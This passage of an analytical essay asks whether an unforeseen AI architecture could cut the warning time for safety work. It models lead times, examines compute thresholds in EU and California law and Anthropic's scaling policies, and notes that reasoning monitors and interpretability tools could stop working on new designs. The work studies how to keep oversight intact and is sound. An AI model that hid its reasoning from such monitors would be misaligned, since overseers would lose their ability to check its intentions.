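Byrnes expects the new approach to go from looking irrelevant to AGI to producing superintelligence in zero to two years, with at most 30 person-years of work. LLMs learn by imitating human writing, which quickly makes them useful but limits how far they can go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. The brain-like system would look unimpressive for most of its development, but whatever brought it to human level would soon make it superhuman.

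In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, a critic argues that a weaker version of the breakthrough would come first. Developers would run it on very large clusters before they knew how to make it efficient, and combine it with LLMs to get results sooner. Somebody would use far more compute to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

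The critic also doubts the lesson from Go. Programs took many years to pass through the human range, and even AlphaZero probably needed 30 to 300 times more compute to get from skilled to far beyond the best player. The critic estimates that gap at about 5.5 standard deviations of human ability, and expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute around the level of top experts. At that rate, crossing the same gap would take 4.6 orders of magnitude more compute, or nearly five years if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

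Byrnes replies that adding imitation would hold a brain-like system back, and that developers already use the parts of the brain worth copying into LLMs. Another commenter argues that evolution improves things in small steps, each useful in itself, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many separate innovations. This suggests that progress would be gradual, though the commenter admits that one innovation could still account for most of the benefit. A third commenter compares the problem to copying a steam engine piece by piece, where nothing works until the last piece is in place.

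The critic has the stronger argument, because developers have strong incentives to use a half-finished method as soon as it helps, and Byrnes has no example of a learning algorithm that went from useless to superhuman in all areas. But the dispute matters little for the arrival date. Even if the new approach matures instantly, the 90th percentile falls only from 27 years to 22.

### Have recent results settled the question?

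People who expect current methods to suffice can point to the poor record of predictions about what LLMs can't do. When AI Futures Project took questions on Astral Codex Ten, someone asked about sceptics who think transformers need a massive paradigm shift. One reply said that the claim of fundamental limits "has taken repeated hits", most obviously from reasoning models. It also granted that sceptics still had good objections about how fast AI is progressing, how uneven its abilities are and how far it still has to go.

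In the mixture, new evidence about what LLMs can do changes p. If a forecaster sees a result they think is twice as likely when current methods suffice as when they don't, p rises from 0.70 to 0.82. The 90th percentile then falls from 27 years to 16, but the median changes by less than a year.

Deciding what counts as a current method is difficult. A sceptic who said in 2023 that models trained only to predict text would never reason well could claim that reasoning training was the missing idea. A defender of LLMs would reply that it was an ordinary improvement to the same systems. If forecasters relabel every successful new idea as a current method, p will rise after each success even when the sceptics were right that AI needed a new idea. A forecaster should therefore fix the list of current methods before estimating p, and model any discovery outside the list with the hazard rate.

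### The long tail in expert forecasts

Expert surveys produce distributions with a long late tail, much like the mixture's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

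These years assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 0.8 probability that it does gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median is therefore in the late 2050s, and the 90th percentile is after 2100, if AGI arrives at all.

The institute's published summary doesn't support reading this as a widespread belief that AI needs a breakthrough. The institute asked panelists what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the summary doesn't include their answers.

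The definition explains some of the delay. The AI system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, be commercially available, and cost no more than five times as much as the person. A system could transform research years before it met that standard.

The experts also expected slow progress on tasks that current methods were already getting better at. They gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. At the start of the survey, the longest tasks AI could complete at that success rate took an hour and a half. Their forecast implies that this length doubles about every 20 months, compared with the seven months METR first measured for tasks completed with 50% success. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR published a result of 3.1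 hours before the survey closed. At least part of the long tail therefore seems to come from general caution about the pace of AI, which recent results have not supported.

Disagreement among experts can also produce a long tail. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If 70% of a panel were sure that current methods suffice and 30% were sure that they don't, averaging their forecasts would give the mixture's distribution, even though no panel member believed it.

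In about 2021, Karnofsky gave a one-in-three chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2100. The obstacles he listed included the difficulty of collecting training data for some crucial tasks, and the possibility that others could not be learned by any amount of trial and error. Only the second would require a new approach to learning, since years of data collection might overcome the first. A forecaster who attributes that entire one-in-three chance to a missing breakthrough will therefore set p too low.

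## How much time would safety preparation have?

If advanced AI needs a breakthrough that nobody has made yet, people may have decades to prepare. But a breakthrough that comes when advanced AI is already close can shorten the remaining time after people have made their plans.

### Lead time with and without a jump

The small jump model gives a rough idea of how much preparation time a breakthrough could take away. It has 6 OOMs to go, growth of 1 OOM a year, and at most one 2-OOM breakthrough, with a hazard rate of 0.1. If the warning is the first system within 2 OOMs of the requirement, then without a breakthrough the warning comes in year 4 and AI arrives in year 6, which gives a lead time of 2 years.

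If the breakthrough comes in year T, there are four cases.

- Before year 2, the jump leaves effective compute below the warning level. Steady growth then reaches the warning in year 2 and the requirement in year 4, so the lead time is still 2 years.
- Between years 2 and 4, the jump itself sets off the warning. AI arrives in year 4, so the lead time is 4 − T.
- Between years 4 and 6, the warning has already come, and the jump covers all the remaining distance. The lead time is T − 4.
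- After year 6, AI has already arrived, with 2 years of warning.

The lead time is therefore under 2 years if the breakthrough comes between years 2 and 6, and under 1 year if it comes between years 3 and 5. The chance of no breakthrough by year t is e<sup>−0.1t</sup>, so

P(under 2 years) = e<sup>−0.2</sup> − e<sup>−0.6</sup> = 0.819 − 0.549 = 27%

P(under 1 year) = e<sup>−0.3</sup> − e<sup>−0.5</sup> = 0.741 − 0.607 = 13%

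The possibility of a breakthrough shortens the average lead time by about three months, to 1.7 years. A planner who looked only at the average would miss that most futures lose no lead time, though some lose almost all of it.

Removing past jumps from the trend lowers steady growth to 0.8 OOMs a year but makes little difference. The lead time is then 2.5 years in 69% of futures, but still under 2 years in 24% and under 1 year in 12%.

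The size of the jump and a rising hazard rate matter more. The table keeps steady growth at 1 OOM a year.

| Size of jump | Hazard rate per year | Lead time under 2 years | Lead time under 1 year | Shortest lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 0.1 | 19% | 0% | 1 year |
| 2 OOMs | 0.1 | 27% | 13% | none |
| 4 OOMs | 0.1 | 45% | 30% | none |
| 2 OOMs | 0.05, doubling every year | 79% | 50% | none |

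With a 4-OOM jump, 15% of futures have no warning, because the breakthrough moves developers from below the warning level to the requirement in one step. In the last row, the hazard rate rises as AI takes over research, so the breakthrough is most likely in the years when it would shorten the lead time most.

If breakthroughs happen at a constant rate, a higher rate makes a short lead time more likely only up to a point. For 2-OOM jumps, the historical record is consistent with rates from about 0.004 to 0.24 a year, and the chance of a lead time under 2 years ranges from 2% to 38% across those rates. No constant rate would raise that chance much above 38%, because if breakthroughs were very frequent, one would usually come before year 2, too early to shorten the lead time.

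An earlier warning helps. In this model the lead time can't fall below

(distance from warning to requirement − size of jump) ÷ yearly growth

If people acted when the first system came within 4 OOMs of the requirement, instead of 2, they would always have at least 2 years. But on the smooth path they would be acting four years ahead, and they would need to know the requirement fairly well. Davidson's range for a similar distance was 1 to 8 OOMs. If jump sizes have a heavy tail, no warning distance guarantees time to prepare.

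### The delay between discovery and use

So far we have assumed that the jump takes effect on the day of the discovery. The transformer took much longer to make a difference. The paper came out in June 2017, OpenAI trained the first GPT model in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019, and GPT-3 followed in mid-2020, three years after the paper.

Developers spent much of that delay scaling up training runs. GPT-3 used more than ten thousand times as much compute as the largest model in the 2017 paper. Alexander notes that developers today already have the chips. They would still have to test a new design at intermediate sizes, adapt software to it and complete a training run that might last months.

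Automated research could shorten the engineering too. The philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin, in an August 2026 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that AI's ability to improve itself depends largely on what progress requires. Current models may be able to make small, measurable improvements, but they haven't shown they can produce rare creative ideas such as connectionism, the idea behind neural networks. Turning a known design into a working product mostly takes small, measurable improvements. AI could therefore shorten the delay after a discovery without making discoveries more frequent, which would leave less time for safety preparation.

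In the LessWrong comments on *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by Ord, one commenter expects thinking about algorithms to go at least a hundred times faster once AI has made half of all people unemployable and doubled the pace of technological progress. The commenter thinks AI could then go from the level of the best people to far beyond it with the equivalent of ten years of human thought and a retraining run of at most a month. At a hundred times human speed, ten years of thought would take about five weeks. Another commenter replies that automated researchers would soon use up the improvements available on existing chips and have to wait for new ones. A third doubts the hundredfold speed-up because an AI that still can't replace the other half of workers may also lack something that research needs.

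The retraining run is the most certain part of this estimate, and a month is a short time to train a frontier system. A delay of several months to a year seems a reasonable guess for the near future, but there is no recent change of standard architecture to check it against.

With a one-year delay, a discovery in year T takes effect in year T + 1. If nobody outside the laboratory knows about it, the warning comes no earlier than before. If the discovery is public and people recognise what it will do, preparation can start on the day of the discovery or the ordinary warning, whichever is earlier.

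If the jump takes effect three months into year 4 and AI arrives with it, the ordinary warning at the start of year 4 would leave three months to prepare. The discovery came nine months before the warning, so people who recognised it would have a year.

| Delay and what people know | Lead time under 2 years | Lead time under 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27% | 13% |
| One year, discovery secret or unrecognised | 30% | 15% |
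| One year, discovery public and recognised | 21% | 0% |

The second row is slightly worse than the first because the model allows only one breakthrough, which is slightly more likely in any given early year than in any given later one. With the transformer's three-year delay and full recognition, the lead time would never fall below 2 years.

The transformer paper was public in 2017, but its main experiments were on translation, and few readers at the time could have inferred GPT-3 from them. Byrnes expects the next approach to look irrelevant until shortly before it succeeds, which would make it even harder to recognise. Secrecy about designs is also a larger obstacle now than in 2017. If there is an even chance that a discovery is both public and recognised, the chance of a lead time under a year is about 7%.

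A developer that keeps a discovery secret still has a year to prepare. Whether anyone else benefits from that year depends on what the developer has to disclose, and most existing rules are based on measurements of something other than the discovery itself.

### Rules triggered by training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it has done so, and can argue that the model should be exempt from the stricter category. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

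Compute is a convenient trigger because developers know the amount in advance. The AI Act's recitals likewise note that developers have to allocate compute before training starts. A capability test can't give such early notice because it requires a trained system.

A jump of 2 OOMs weakens the link between compute and capability. If a new design needs 100 times less compute, a developer can match an older system trained with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP without exceeding the EU threshold, and one trained with 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP without exceeding California's. Ordinary progress has the same effect, but if efficiency triples each year, a 100-fold gain takes about four years, which gives legislators time to respond.

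The first developer to use the new design would probably still be subject to the rules, since a leading laboratory has a strong incentive to put its whole compute budget into it. The thresholds would miss smaller developers who could soon afford the same capability. The leading laboratory's previous model was already above the threshold, so a regulator couldn't tell from the threshold alone that the new model is 100 times as far along.

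The EU has been slow to revise its compute threshold even for ordinary progress. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported a revision. By April 2026 the European Commission had still not committed to a revision, although *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act from 27 July, but the published summary of its changes doesn't mention the compute threshold.

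Raising the threshold would help it avoid covering too many models, but would leave a larger gap after a breakthrough. If raised to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the EU threshold would miss the equivalent of an older 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP system instead of a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP one. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, warns more generally that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

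The AI Act has a partial remedy, since the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities. But someone has to notice the model first, so a regulator relying on this power would need its own tests and access to new systems. If the lead time were under a year, it would have to use both quickly.

### Evaluations spaced by effective compute

A rule based on effective compute should do better, because it counts algorithms as well as chips. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, defined "scaling" to include algorithmic improvements. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary on the next version, quotes the company's original promise to evaluate its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during training, and every three months to cover later fine-tuning.

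A fourfold increase is 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs), so at 1 OOM a year developers reach a new evaluation point about every seven months. They pass three of these points between the warning and the requirement, and a 2-OOM jump takes them past all three at once.

The clause about training runs could in principle solve this problem. Suppose a four-month run with the new design ends at 100 times the previous model's effective compute. The run would pass 4 times the previous model's level after about 5 days, 16 times after 19 days and 64 times after 77 days. Evaluators would get their three tests, two of them in the first three weeks. But to schedule the tests, the developer would have to know how efficient the new design is at each scale, and if the gain depends on scale, nobody knows that before the run.

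Under the original policy, evaluations were also supposed to establish a safety buffer by showing that a model was at least a sixfold scale-up away from dangerous capabilities. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, because its techniques did not let it predict capabilities that far ahead with confidence. It judged the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, and said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. A 100-fold jump would be about 17 times the sixfold buffer, so even perfect evaluations would not have covered it.

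Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold step but replaced the three-month interval with six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. In a full assessment, assessors judged whether a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible post-training methods. They could reasonably exclude such advances when judging one model, but the next model might incorporate one.

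The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 no longer schedules assessments by effective compute. It commits Anthropic to a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It also commits Anthropic to a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

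This handles a jump better than the old schedule, because the size of the step no longer matters and internal models count. In the jump model, 7% of futures have a lead time under six months, and in those futures the whole warning period could fall between two regular reports. Only about 1% have a lead time under 30 days. The weak point is the word "determining", because the clock starts when Anthropic reaches a judgement and the policy sets no fixed test for it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thinks the reports make the company more transparent but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

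The policy's threshold for automated AI research also has a gap. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed compared with the fastest earlier rate over at least three model generations and automation is a plausible cause. A sudden gain from an architecture that people had designed would fail the second test, however large the gain, until the resulting model could do the researchers' work. Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding measures may be sensible, and the lead-time calculations support that.

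### Methods tied to present architectures

A warning is useful only if people have safety measures that work on the new system. Some current safety methods depend on how transformers compute, so they could fail after an architectural breakthrough.

Reading a model's written reasoning is the clearest example. A transformer performs a fixed number of steps for each token it produces, so to work through a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A person or another AI system can check this text for signs of bad intentions, though the check is imperfect because the text need not reflect everything that influenced the model's answer. A design that carried its reasoning in internal numbers, as the LSTM carried a memory from word to word, might need to write down much less.

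In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues for an immediate ban on chains of thought that people can't monitor. Such a ban would keep an architectural change from ending this monitoring, but the larger the breakthrough, the more a developer would be set back by obeying the ban. Giving up a 1.5-fold improvement would set a developer back a few months, while giving up a 100-fold improvement might leave it years behind a competitor who ignored the ban.

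Other methods are less exposed. The measures in Anthropic's 2026 policy differ widely in what they depend on.

| Measure | What it works on | Likely effect of a new architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against theft of models | Computers and people | Little change |
| Logs of all critical AI development | Company activity | Little change |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | Inputs and outputs | Usable if the system still communicates in a readable form |
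| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to cause failures) | Behaviour | Usable, but testers must repeat the work |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Computations inside the network | Researchers may have to rebuild much of it |

The last column contains judgements based on how each measure works, which nobody has tested on a real replacement for the transformer. Some interpretability tools that look for patterns in a network's internal values might work on a new architecture after retraining. Tools that trace information through attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate words to each other, would not work on a network without attention.

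Extra staff can only partly speed up rebuilding, because researchers have to learn how the new design works, then develop tools, then check that the tools are accurate. A laboratory that began this work only when it started training a frontier system might finish after the system was in use.

### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Breakthroughs make both the date and the design of very capable AI uncertain, so people have to decide how much effort to put into each possibility. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at existential risk* (2014) sets out the main considerations. The argument for waiting, which he calls "nearsightedness", is that people see distant threats poorly, so they often work on the wrong problem or solution.

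Several effects favour acting early. Changes of direction, training and better organisation are more valuable the sooner they come. Effort can also produce more effort, and Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could well yield a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in sequence. He thought it plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much.

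Ord therefore recommended spending a decade building up people and resources, then moving to direct research on particular risks. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That decade is now over, so by Ord's reasoning direct research should be taking a larger share of the work. But the possibility of a new architecture makes nearsightedness a problem again, because research on transformers could turn out to be about the wrong system.

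Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason to do direct work early. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on safety by then, so each extra unit of work matters more. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work done on it, which makes the value of one more unit proportional to 1 divided by the total. For AI within twenty years (S) and AI in the five decades after that (L), this gives

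value of work on S ÷ value of work on L = (p<sub>S</sub>/p<sub>L</sub>) × (n<sub>S</sub>/n<sub>L</sub>) × (r<sub>L</sub>/r<sub>S</sub>)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work people will do on the problem before AI arrives.

Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median guesses for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together, these make direct work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable. The product ranges from about 0.1 with the lowest guesses to about 150 with the highest.

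He also tried a model in which work today causes proportionally more work later. The ratio then depends on the probabilities and on how much work people have already done on each problem. With the median guesses, it is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models and concluded that neither kind of work was hugely better. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work; why we should probably be spending more now* considers the related question of when to spend philanthropic money.

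The formula also applies to short and long lead times, with an important difference in how well the work can be targeted. Cotton-Barratt's respondents thought work on early AI would be better targeted because the near future is easier to predict. If AI arrives early because of an unknown architecture, that advantage disappears, and the work may be worse targeted than work on later AI.

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Broad Timelines*, which argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates, instead of choosing a short or a long timeline, because well-informed experts disagree so much. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He warns officials against picking whichever credible date suits them, and against waiting for the uncertainty to go away, since it probably won't until the events are under way.

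Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge much more against early arrival. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or longer, such as founding a field or training students. A book, for example, takes about five years to have its full effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. He adds that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours direct work and can matter more than the risk of being too late. For someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have its full effect, he guesses it is still the best about half the time after these adjustments.

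Longer timelines also give the technology more time to change. Ord points out that large language models and transformers did not exist nine years before he wrote. He infers that people planning for late arrival should be less enthusiastic about approaches that depend on details of today's world. The same applies to early arrival if a breakthrough causes it.

In the comments on *Broad Timelines*, one critic accepts the wide distribution of arrival dates but says most people should still focus on short timelines, and expects this focus to do little harm if AI comes late. Another commenter disagrees, saying that companies have used the possibility of early arrival to justify pushing the technology forward themselves. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord agrees that work on short timelines is more concrete, more neglected and aimed at the period when society will be least prepared, but he still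 argues for a balanced portfolio of work across short and long timelines.

### The case for preparing mainly for the expected path

In the jump model, 73% of futures have the full 2 years of warning. The 2-OOM jump is also on the large side. If the largest plausible jump is 1 OOM, every future has at least a year of warning.

It is hard to know how to prepare for an unknown architecture. People can study how today's systems fail, test safeguards on them and correct mistakes, and some of what they learn will apply to whatever comes next. Research on hypothetical future systems can't be tested this way. False alarms are another problem. Cotton-Barratt worried that if the field seemed confident that AI would arrive early and it didn't, the field would look silly and find it harder to get attention later. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because the media reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a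 precise prediction.

Cotton-Barratt's formula can roughly compare the value of work aimed at futures with short and long lead times. Futures with a lead time under a year have 13% of the probability and the rest have 87%, a ratio of 0.155. Typical lead times in the two groups are about 0.5 and 1.9 years, so if people prepare at a constant pace after the warning, the short-lead futures get about 26% as much work. Each extra unit of work aimed at them is then 0.155 ÷ 0.26, or 60%, as valuable as a unit aimed at the others. If the work aimed at short-lead futures is half as relevant because it is poorly targeted, that falls to 30%.

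The answer changes if effort builds up after the warning, as governments and companies join in. If the pace of work rises in proportion to the time since the warning, total work grows with the square of the lead time. The short-lead futures then get only about 7% as much work, and a unit of well-aimed work for them is worth 2.3 times as much. If the work is poorly aimed, that multiple falls to slightly more than 1.

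On these numbers, most safety research should address the systems developers are building now, because research depends most on targeting the right architecture. Security, incident plans and legal powers require little knowledge of the architecture, but they take a long time to set up. A government that adds capability tests to its compute threshold benefits even if no breakthrough occurs, and if one does, it doesn't have to pass a new law in the months afterward.
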